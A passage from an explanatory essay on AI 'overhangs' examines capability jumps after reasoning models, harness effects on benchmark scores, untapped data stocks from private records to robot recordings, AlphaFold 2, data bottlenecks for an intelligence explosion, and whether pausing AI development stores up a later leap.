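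At least one company may have used up the easy part of this overhang even faster. According to the notes in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, o3's reinforcement learning took about 10 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. A slide from xAI's Grok 4 launch in July 2025 implied 100 per cent for that model, which Epoch treats as the upper end of its range. If the slide was accurate, xAI was using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training only ten months after o1-preview's release.

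From that point, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as training as a whole. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's results that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same improvement as from 100 times as much inference. A 10,000-fold increase takes 16 months at tenfold growth every four months, but more than six and a half years at fourfold growth a year. Ord, the paper's author, concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer answers, which cost more to generate.

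### A jump or a faster trend?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the Rosetta Stone study, combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Older scores shift slightly whenever it adds results, so the size of the jump depends on the edition:

| Edition of the index | GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 | Last step, in years of earlier progress |
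|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | 125.8 | 130.0 | 135.2 | 1.6 |
| Data of September 2026 | 126.2 | 130.0 | 135.8 | 1.9 |

The record had been rising by 3.0 to 3.3 points a year, and o1-preview raised it by more than 5 points in twelve weeks. That put o1-preview 1.4 to 1.7 years ahead of the trend, after subtracting the twelve weeks as AI Impacts' formula requires. Given the newer edition's margin of error for o1-preview's score, the lead could be anywhere from half a year to almost three years. All of these figures are far below the ten years AI Impacts required for a discontinuity.

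Even 1.7 years is probably too high, because ordinary models were also improving faster by then. Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting ordinary ones. On the day o1-preview came out, the lines were 4.7 points apart, which is about nine months of progress at the ordinary models' rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an ordinary model, matched o1-preview's score in February 2025, less than five months after o1-preview came out.

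The faster growth that followed the jump was more important than the jump itself. The record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for ordinary models. By June 2026 the reasoning record stood at 162, about 18 points above the extrapolated trend for ordinary models. The initial jump accounts for fewer than 5 of those points, and faster growth accounts for the rest.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and checking how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, the best description was a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by growth two to three times as fast as before. Those three measures depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit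 working code on it and cannot use outside tools. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

The METR time horizon was one of the three measures that accelerated. It is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In the figures Epoch AI published alongside its index, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 18.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling about every eight and a half months. At that rate it would have reached 23 minutes by September 2024, when o1-preview was released with a horizon of 22. It then doubled about every four months, to 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. These figures show a faster trend after o1-preview but no jump at its release, though its true horizon could have been anywhere from 12 to 41 minutes.

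The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that the index sped up around April 2024, and the range of likely dates ended in August, before o1-preview came out. One model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, may have distorted that result. The analysis gave it a score of 132.3 and dated it to May 2024, but the newer edition gives the May version only 127.2 and a September version 132.7. Ho and colleagues also caution that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break in a line.

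A point on the index is not a natural unit, either. *General capability*, a forum post, compares it to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. So if the index rises twice as fast, AI capability need not be improving exactly twice as fast. This objection applies less to the time horizon, because minutes are a real unit. Growth in the time horizon also sped up, roughly twofold on the figures above, although Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the increase at only 40 per cent.

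So the evidence fits a small release of stored ability, followed by something that lasted longer. Stored ability released all at once would have produced the jump but not the 21 months of faster growth. Larger reinforcement-learning budgets could explain some of that growth, since developers raised them in steps. But the rapid expansion of those budgets should have been ending by 2026, and the index kept rising at the faster rate until at least June 2026. Other laboratories may still have had room to expand their budgets, or longer answers and better methods may have sustained the growth.

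### One model, two scores

A better harness can also improve a model's performance without any further training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides an unusually clear example from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the same day.

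ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies. With this harness, a model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
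|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning effort. This suggests that access to its earlier work mattered more than thinking longer before each move. On the games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

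Because the parameters were the same, Astra must already have had whatever ability it needed to play these games, and better software brought it out at once. That makes the result stronger evidence of latent ability than a comparison between a base model and a trained one, but weaker evidence of an overhang, because developers who built on OpenAI's models could already switch on the two features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described them on 29 July, more than a month before Astra's release, using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The low score is therefore partly a result of testing the model without memory it would normally have.

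The higher figure also exaggerates the progress between models. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness. This is still a very large gain for two models released about two months apart, and a change of harness cannot explain it. The two scores also cannot show how much ability remains hidden in Astra on other work, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. A score of 99.9 per cent leaves almost nothing for this test to measure.

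## Untapped data: text, private records and sensor streams

New data gives a model more to learn, unlike a better harness, which makes better use of what the model has already learned. In Bostrom's content overhang, a machine learns to read and then quickly absorbs the internet's content.

Language models learned to read by training on web text, so there was never a time when a model could read well but had not yet been trained on the web. In 2010, according to Epoch AI, one early neural language model learned from 6.4 million words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens ten years later, and Meta used 30 trillion for Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025. Training text therefore grew nearly five million times in fifteen years, or a little under threefold a year. Developers used more text whenever they had the hardware to train on it, so public text never went unused for long.

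In 2014, one participant in *Superintelligence 6* suspected that the content overhang was largely used up, and added that it could only happen once anyway. Another doubted that fast reading would be enough, because people learn difficult jobs mainly by practising them and thinking about what went wrong. That doubt has become more important as developers have used up the easily available text.

### How much text is left

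*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the supply of public text written by people. Its 2024 update starts from Google's index, estimated at about 250 billion pages. An average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. The update's median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

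Much of the text on the web is junk. The research summarised in Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* assumes that between 10 and 40 per cent of it can be used for training without a significant loss of performance. A model can also train on the same text several times, which the research counts as equivalent to having three to five times as much fresh text. Keeping a fifth of the web and counting it four times gives about 400 trillion tokens. The summary gives the usable total as about 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

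This total includes repeats. The distinct pages probably contain around 75 trillion to 100 trillion tokens, so a developer that trains on 30 trillion tokens of distinct public text is using about a third of the good material.

Using up the rest takes more than downloading it. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the number of parameters is N = D / 20, and the formula for training compute becomes:

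training compute = 6 × N × D = 0.3 × D²

Ten times the data therefore goes with a hundred times the compute:

| Training text | Training compute at 20 tokens per parameter | Compared with Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | About half |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 54 times |
| 3,000 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^30 FLOP | 5,400 times |

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will take about two and a half years to go from Grok 4's level to the second row, and more than five to reach the third. Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole supply in about 2028, and thought it very likely by 2032. Developers can use it all sooner by training smaller models for longer, since smaller models are cheaper to run. With 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, a run on 300 trillion tokens takes only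 11 times Grok 4's compute.

People could not quickly write a comparable amount of text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. AI can write more cheaply, and by early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on the output of other models tends to become less varied and less accurate, unless the training data still includes human writing or a program can check the results.

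Data shortages have probably begun to matter already. Forethought thinks progress in 2025 would have been faster with more high-quality web text, and that reinforcement learning and other new methods made up for the shortage.

### A million times more data

Public text is a tiny part of what computers store. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, a 2025 Institute for Progress essay by Andrew Trask and Lacey Strahm, argues that AI developers' problem is access to data, not scarcity. They put the world's digitised data at 180 to 200 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes) and note that Meta's largest training set was only about 180 terabytes. The first figure is about a billion times the second, far more than the million in the essay's title.

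However, the number of zettabytes is a poor measure of what a model could learn from. The figure is close to a forecast by IDC, a market research company, that the world would reach 175 zettabytes in 2025. IDC (2025) defines this measure as all the data created, captured, replicated or consumed in a year, so a film streamed to a million homes adds to the total with every stream. People also delete or overwrite nearly all of this data. IDC found that the world created or replicated 64.2 zettabytes in 2020 and kept less than 2 per cent of the new data into 2021.

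If the same share of 180 zettabytes survived, the remaining 3.6 zettabytes would still be 20 million times the size of Meta's training set. But hardly any of it can be text. Villalobos et al. estimated that social media platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens and messaging apps about another quadrillion. Adding the web brings the total to 3 quadrillion. At six terabytes per trillion tokens, the conversion Trask and Strahm use, all this text would take up 18 petabytes, or one ten-millionth of the 180 zettabytes.

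Opening the private archives of this kind of text would give developers about 100 times as much text as Behemoth's training set and delay the data shortage by about a year and a half. Company documents would add to that, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

Hardware also limits how much data can be used for training. Trask and Strahm doubt that any laboratory secretly trains on 10 to 100 times more data than its rivals, because it would need 10 to 100 times as much compute. The same limit applies to their own proposal. Even if a model stayed the same size, training it on a million times more data would take a million times more compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, that increase would take more than eight years.

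Private records are more valuable for what they cover than for their volume. Hospitals record what happened to patients after treatment, and factories record how machines behaved before they broke, but web pages contain little of this information. Trask and Strahm point out that organisations also check such records for errors, because their work depends on them.

These records remain closed partly because anyone who buys a copy of the data can use or resell it in competition with the original owner, so most companies keep their data to themselves. Patients and customers never agreed to have their records used for AI, and privacy law often forbids it. Rival companies hold complementary data but have little wish to combine it. Copyright is another risk. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Data Crunch* reports that lawsuits over training data have led to some of the largest copyright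 settlements ever.

Trask and Strahm propose attribution-based control, in which data owners would decide which of an AI system's predictions their data may support, and would earn money each time their data is used. Users would choose which sources to draw on. This requires a system that keeps each owner's contribution separate, for example in its own part of the network or in a database that the model queries. Trask and Strahm want the US government to pay for the first versions, as it did for the early internet.

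If the scheme works, data will probably become available one contract at a time. A sudden release is more plausible where a single owner already has a large archive and the right to use it. Google, which owns YouTube, may be one such owner. The US government may be another, and the Foundation for American Innovation recommends that it open more of its records.

### AlphaFold 2

Protein structures are the best example so far of a stock of data that became far more useful when a new method arrived. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Biologists began depositing structures in the Protein Data Bank in 1971. By 2020 it held about 170,000, which would have cost around $17 billion to replace at a commonly used estimate of $100,000 each.

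Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested how well computers can predict these shapes. The organisers give each team the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures how much of the protein the prediction puts in the right place. Scores above about 90 are comparable with laboratory results.

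DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in CASP14, the 2020 contest. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, and the next best team's error was nearly three times as large. In the category for the hardest proteins, the best median score was about 40 in 2016, about 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold won, and 87 in 2020.

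How sudden AlphaFold 2's gain was depends on where the trend starts. By AI Impacts' formula, its 27-point gain over two years came less than a year early compared with a prior trend of 10 points a year. But the best scores in this category had barely improved in the decade before 2016. Against the average rate from 2006 to 2018, the gain came about 14 years early, enough to count as a discontinuity.

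AlphaFold 2 learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank, and for each new protein it also searched databases of billions of sequences for relatives in other species. These relatives are useful because positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably close to each other in the folded protein. Predictions were much worse for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, so the sequence databases were essential.

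The archive grew by less than a fifth in the two years after 2018, so its growth explains little of the gain. DeepMind's engineers had redesigned the network to pass information back and forth between the related sequences and a developing estimate of the protein's shape. They also had an early version predict the structures of about 350,000 unsolved proteins and added its highest-confidence predictions to the training data. Later evidence also suggests that the method explains more of the gain than the archive's growth. A group at Columbia University rebuilt the system as OpenFold and found that training on around 10,000 protein chains, less than 8 per cent of the training set, brought it close to full accuracy.

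The archive contained 10,000 structures by about 2000, so part of the data may have been underused for two decades. Researchers used the archive in that period, mainly by copying the shapes of similar proteins, but they could not learn general rules of folding from it. The first 10,000 structures were less varied than a sample of 10,000 from the later archive, so a model would probably have learned less from them.

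Compute was not the bottleneck by 2020. DeepMind trained the final system in about eleven days on 128 processor cores, using at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or about a fiftieth of the compute used to train GPT-3. That would have been a very large amount in 2000. Data, method and compute were all necessary, but in 2018 the main thing missing was the method.

The result then spread quickly through copying. Within two years of the contest, DeepMind and its partners had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had worked out in fifty years.

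Few other archives are like this one. Biologists deposited their structures in a standard format, anyone could download them, and each entry paired a question with its measured answer. The contest also showed within months whether a new method worked. Most hospital or company records have none of these advantages, so a clever method alone would not be enough to make use of them.

### Does every breakthrough need a new dataset?

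Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, a reprint of a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jack Morris, goes further than the AlphaFold case. Morris argues that the main breakthroughs in language models and their forerunners came from new sources of data, and that the methods were mostly decades old:

| Breakthrough | Data it made usable |
|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Labelled photographs |
| Transformers (2017) | Text from the web |
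| Training on human feedback (2022) | People's judgements of good answers |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Programs that check answers |

He suggests that developers might have got similar results from LSTMs or another design if nobody had invented the Transformer. His main evidence is a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it performed as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. He infers that every dataset limits how much any method can learn from it.

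That inference is too strong. Two methods can get equal results because they share a weakness. People learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that models need, so current methods cannot be close to learning all they could from the data.

The cases also support him unevenly, since neither ImageNet nor web text was enough on its own for rapid progress. ImageNet was available for two contests before AlexNet, and other methods made only modest progress with it. Web text existed long before the Transformer was introduced in 2017, but if the extrapolation by Gundlach's team is roughly right, an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times more compute than a Transformer to learn as much from a large amount of it.

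Reasoning models are an odd fit for the data overhang thesis, since a calculator or compiler only checks the model's own attempts and contains no data to learn from. Compilers were available for decades, but they could not help train a language model until the model sometimes wrote correct code. They were an unused resource until developers reached that threshold with larger models.

Board games are a clear exception. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours without any human games, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Its developers supplied only the rules, and it used a great deal of compute to generate its own data by playing against itself. Morris could count self-play as a new data source, but then almost any advance in training would qualify and the thesis would predict very little.

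A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Data and methods complement each other, so a breakthrough is likely when a method becomes good enough to use a large source of data that earlier methods could not. If so, it is worth looking for such sources, and Morris suggests video and robots.

### Video, cars and robots

People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 30,000 years of footage each year. Morris considers this far more data than all the text on the internet. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's stock of video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion text tokens, and its stock of images to another 300 trillion. The total is about three times the text of the indexed web but about half their estimate for the whole web, and they conclude that it would not prevent a data shortage. These conversions are rough, because a second of video can convert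 to a handful of tokens or to thousands, depending on how much detail the model needs.

Cars could provide even more. If a million cars each recorded an hour of driving a day, they would collect 365 million hours a year, or about 42,000 years of driving. With one camera per car recording one megabyte a second, that would be 1.3 exabytes of data, about 7,000 times the size of Behemoth's training set.

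Most of those hours would add very little. If every driver made the same one-hour round trip each day, the fleet would cover at most a million different hours of road, or 114 years of driving instead of 42,000. Repeated trips show new weather and traffic, but a model would learn little from the two-hundredth quiet drive along the same street.

The situations that matter most are also rare. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the fleet would travel about 11 billion miles in a year. At the American rate of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, the recordings would include about 140 deaths. Near misses are much more common, but engineers would have to find them in hundreds of millions of uneventful hours.

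A recording is also much less useful if it leaves out what the person did. To learn driving by imitation, a system needs data on both what the driver saw and how the driver moved the wheel and pedals. A car can store both, but a film of someone kneading dough does not record how hard the hands pressed. Researchers can sometimes infer the missing actions from video, though this is easier for key presses than for the force in a person's fingers. In 2022, OpenAI recorded about 2,000 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, including every key press and mouse movement, and used the recordings to train a model to infer the actions in 70,000 hours of online video. A second model learned to play from those videos and the inferred actions.

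Even perfect recordings mainly show what competent people do when things go well. A system that copies those people will make small errors, which can lead it into situations they never faced, where it has no example to follow. Developers usually deal with this by letting the system practise in a simulator or under supervision, which produces new data.

Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from, so developers are building datasets themselves, and several groups have measured how much the extra data help. In work presented in 2025, Fanqi Lin and colleagues trained robot arms on simple tasks such as pouring water. The robots' performance in unfamiliar places followed a power law, in which each doubling of the number of different places and objects in the training data brought a similar proportional improvement. Adding more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Four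 people collected enough varied data in one afternoon to train robots that succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in new settings, although on only two tasks.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, similarly found in 2025 that robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms performed better in new homes when their training data covered more homes. With about 100 homes, they performed almost as well as a version trained in the test homes.

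Larger datasets have continued the pattern. Waymo reported in 2025 that its models' ability to predict traffic improved along a power law as it increased training compute, using up to 500,000 hours of driving. The imagined fleet would record that much in half a day. The robotics company Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of real robot work and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It also reported a power law, though this comes from its own tests. In those tests, a small model stopped benefiting from more data while larger ones kept improving. In February 2026, Nvidia researchers trained a model called EgoScale on nearly 21,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint, with their hand movements labelled. Its prediction error fell steadily as the amount of video grew, and lower error correlated with better performance by a real robot hand.

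Robot learning therefore seems to improve predictably with data, at least in the ranges and tasks that these groups have tried. But predictable progress can still be slow. If each tenfold increase in data halves a robot's failures, a robot that fails at one task in five needs more than 40 million times as much data to fail only once in a thousand. Steady improvement of this kind also wouldn't produce a sudden jump in ability unless somebody quickly obtained far more data or found a method that learns much more from each hour of data.

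### Human skill as a reserve

A method of that kind is central to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), which distinguishes three shortages. Developers may lack quantity, meaning more of the same kind of data; quality, meaning examples that show the same skill at a higher level; or coverage, meaning examples of a skill that is missing from their data altogether. For example, a developer with a million finished spreadsheets may have no record of how anyone built one.

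Forethought thinks the quantity of data would matter least during a software intelligence explosion. Better software, by definition, gets the same result from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

Quality is a bigger problem. So far, developers have mostly obtained better data from people, by paying experts to demonstrate their work or by turning existing software into training exercises. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Such projects collect skill that people already have or have put into things they made. This skill is also an untapped stock, but it runs out once AI is as good as the experts.

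Beyond that level, AI would have to produce examples better than any that exist. One way is to run a model for a long time on a problem, then train the next model to give the same answer quickly. Another is to set tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. Forethought expects both to work, but to require more compute than copying an expert.

Forethought argues that this would slow an intelligence explosion, but that progress would still accelerate. Suppose the first stage would otherwise take four months and the second one month. If making better-than-human data makes both take 50% longer, they take six months and six weeks, so the second is still much shorter. The argument depends on the extra difficulty being about the same at each stage. If high-quality data became steadily harder to make, later stages would be slowed more than earlier ones.

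Gaps in training data cause a further delay, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so the AI may be worse at improving its own invention than it was at improving the Transformer. It could write the material itself, but that would take time and compute. Forethought would be surprised if all these delays together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

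### What a faster learner could use

Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person takes in over a lifetime. A more sample-efficient method would make much smaller datasets useful. If a skill now takes 10 billion tokens of examples to teach and a new method needs only a thousandth as many, an insurance company's 10 million tokens of claims records would be enough. Thousands of small archives would become useful at about the same time. Hardware would also be less of an obstacle, because training on less data takes less compute.

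This is the most plausible way for a data overhang to cause a leap, and Forethought expects something like it. People show that such learning is possible, and AI researchers could pursue it through new training methods, better in-context learning, or practice on synthetic examples. A method developed on digital tasks might also work elsewhere. For example, the AlphaZero method can train a network to play either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess cannot play Go.

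The data could then come quickly if people cooperated. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI companies would have more than 300 years of recorded experience in each. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

Owners might still refuse to sell their data. Forethought expects that AI companies could offer more than the data are worth to a single firm, perhaps in shares, or could train a model that only the owner may use. But it also describes how such deals could fail. Suppose three firms each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9, so each could receive $3. If only two sell, profits are $5, and the third can demand the $4 that its data would add. Each firm does best by holding out while the others sell,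 so a deal that would help all three may never happen.

### When the data do not exist

Sceptics accept much of this but argue that sample efficiency, which lets a learner do more with scarce examples, cannot help where nobody has recorded any. Much skilled work depends on knowledge that people pick up by trying things in a particular place, such as how a factory's machines tend to fail or which of a client's demands are serious. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, therefore thinks an intelligence explosion would have to be "broadly deployed", with AI systems learning in workplaces across the economy.

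Simulations may not solve this, because building a realistic one requires already knowing how the real situation works. A chess program can immediately check whether it has won, but an AI researcher in a data centre cannot easily check whether a simulated negotiation ended as a real one would. If the simulation is unrealistic, more computing power would only provide more practice at the wrong task.

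The shortage could also affect AI research before any explosion starts. Forethought concedes that developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers choose their next experiment. If skills learned by reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to prepare data for most parts of the research process. A reader of the article made the stronger objection that good judgement in a fast-moving field has to be learned from very few examples, so research may be unable to accelerate until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. In that case, the explosion could not be the source of this efficiency, because it would need it to start.

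Data may also become more valuable as models improve. willdepue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that automating a whole job requires examples of all its tasks, and that each missing dataset therefore matters more when the others are in place. This is close to the minimum rule, in which the scarcest input sets the limit.

Forethought has a fair answer to some of this. An AI can learn on the job once companies employ it, so not all its data has to come from existing records. Thousands of copies can also share what they learn, so they should need far less time than one copy learning alone.

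But some outcomes take years to appear, however many copies of an AI are learning. A thousand cameras running for four months record more than 300 years of work, but they follow no project for longer than four months. They cannot show whether a bridge design holds up for twenty years or a drug causes harm after five. An AI would have to predict such outcomes from theory, wait for them, or learn from records begun decades ago. Most of those records belong to hospitals, companies and governments, so how soon an AI could learn from them would depend on when the owners agreed to share them.

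## Does pausing AI development store up a later leap?

If a government banned large training runs, chip makers would keep improving their chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. If the government then lifted the ban, developers could use the chips and methods that had accumulated, and AI might improve faster than it would have without a pause. The blogger felipecalerof calls this a snapback in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026). Safety researchers would have less time to study each level of ability before the next one arrived, so the pause might do more harm than good.

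The same thing could happen without a ban. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, considers a plateau that begins because investors lose patience or a technical approach stops working. Computing power would keep getting cheaper, since many industries pay for it, and progress afterwards could be explosive. He also describes an adoption overhang, in which businesses that had got used to AI during the plateau would take up the next generation much faster than they took up ChatGPT, leaving less time to find its faults.

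### Altman's case for an early start

Altman, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), used the idea as a reason not to wait. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and for the step from the first AGI to much more powerful systems to be slow. An early arrival seemed to make coordination easier, and a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang", because the world would have fewer chips on which to run copies of the AGI or train its successors. Altman was still open to some kinds of slowdown. The text, which OpenAI published as company policy, also says that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit the growth of training compute.

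In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares call the overhang argument against pausing a bad one. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computers might still be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, which could then run thousands of faster AIs. They think there is plenty of room for such efficiency gains, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. Racing ahead would therefore use up spare hardware but leave better algorithms still to be discovered. They also doubt that meeting ever smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach people how to make them safe.

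They also accuse Altman of using the argument as an excuse, citing his rush to build far more computing hardware as evidence that he didn't mean it. The charge has some force, because having more chips in the world when AGI arrives would allow more copies of it to run, which he had said an early start would avoid. He could answer that OpenAI uses new chips at once, so they never sit idle. That answer covers training, but once training ends, the same chips become free to run the model. Even if Altman did not act on his argument, it could still be sound.

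### Resuming or catching up

Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) examines the argument using two simplified models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind. In the other, the level of AI that developers could build keeps rising during the pause, and they reach that level as soon as the pause ends. Stein-Perlman thought reality was somewhere between the two models but did not know where. The answer also matters to a company that pauses alone, because it would lose its lead if its progress resumed at the old rate but keep much of it if catching up were easy.

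Suppose the largest training run grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. (The doubling time is an assumption. Epoch AI's figure for AI chips, a 30 per cent gain each year, would give a factor of 1.7 over two years.) After a two-year ban, the old budget would buy a run twice as large as the last one. Without the ban, the largest run would have been 5 × 5 = 25 times as large.

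To catch up fully, a developer needs another factor of 12.5, which has to come from a bigger budget. Some of that growth has gone into longer runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that the time developers spend training leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which roughly doubles it in two years. The rest has gone into using more hardware at once:

25 ≈ 2 (cheaper computing) × 2 (longer runs) × 6.4 (more hardware at once)

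Longer training runs cannot produce a sudden leap because they take longer to finish. Epoch AI also expects runs of more than about nine months to stop being worthwhile, a limit developers are likely to reach around 2027. Whether developers catch up after a pause, rather than just resume, therefore depends mostly on whether they can quickly get six times as much hardware.

If better algorithms raised efficiency threefold a year during the two-year ban, the doubled run would have 18 times the effective compute of the last run before it, and full catch-up would bring 225 times. But a cap on FLOP would not stop developers from using most of these improvements straight away. A run at the old limit would also be nine times as effective after two years. Only algorithms that help solely in larger runs would go unused until the cap was lifted.

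The progress stored up during a pause is easy to overstate. One defender of the overhang argument estimated that after a three-year pause, the next training run could be about 32,000 times larger in effect: 64-fold from better chips, 64-fold from better algorithms and eightfold from bigger budgets. At the rates used here, three years without a pause would bring a factor of 125 × 27, or about 3,400. The estimate therefore implies that a pause would leave AI far ahead of where it would otherwise have been, partly because it assumes three generations of chips in three years, each four times better than the last.

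### What decides how much developers catch up

Stein-Perlman asks whether developers can skip a step in scale, and how much worse a model as large as GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would presumably go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 the year before. The scaling mistake that Chinchilla corrected gives a rough idea of the effect of inexperience. It was equivalent to losing a factor of two to four in compute, which would leave most of a 25-fold increase intact.

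Data center construction may be a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* mentions a site in Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe planned to expand to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, and a larger one for Meta that will take four or five years. If companies kept building such sites during a ban, the hardware would be ready when the ban ended. If they stopped, they would need years to catch up, and people would see the construction.

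Critics of the overhang argument say that a pause would shrink every input to AI progress at once. Chip makers would expect fewer sales and spend less on new designs and factories, investors would move their money elsewhere, and fewer students would enter the field. Many of these inputs also depend on one another in sequence, so money could not replace them quickly. Defenders reply that people would still use existing models and buy graphics cards for games, and that chip makers can expand only so fast, whatever the demand. The chip shortage that Second Thoughts describes fits both accounts, since few chips are idle now but factories would have unfilled orders to work through during a pause.

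Whether a pause stores up a later leap depends on what it bans. The five leading laboratories have at most about half of the world's working AI chips, and OpenAI uses roughly half of its chips for research. Final training runs take only about a tenth of research compute, according to felipecalerof. If the other four laboratories resemble OpenAI, banning final training runs at all five would free 2 or 3 per cent of the world's working AI chips.

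Customers would probably stay too. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers do not use the newest models. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites Stanford's finding that 88 per cent of surveyed organisations use AI somewhere, but agent use is still in single digits in almost every business function. Demand for existing models could therefore grow for years.

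Investment based on expectations of future models is harder to sustain during a pause. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that the company's forecast could mean 2.5-fold annual growth until 2027. A company orders that much capacity partly for models it has not yet trained, and it might cancel some orders if a pause prevented it from training them.

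AI progress also speeds up further progress, as Stein-Perlman points out. Better models speed up research, earn money, attract investors and staff, and produce useful data. During a pause on training, developers would keep their existing tools and income but go without whatever the untrained models would have contributed, so they would be less likely to catch up fully afterward.

Finally, for a leap to occur, the ban has to end suddenly. A law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a rival country's success might frighten the government into repealing it. Stein-Perlman recommends planning for the end, for example by raising the ceiling gradually or replacing it with safety tests. A reply to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* likewise says that people could end a pause and then let capabilities increase slowly. They could do so if they ended it by choice, but if a treaty collapsed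 during a crisis, its members would probably not agree on a timetable first.

### More time, or time when it counts?

Even a large overhang would not show that pausing was a mistake. The faster progress later would also have to do more harm than the delay did good. If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause gives people more time before it arrives. In other cases, whether the pause helps depends on when the extra time falls.

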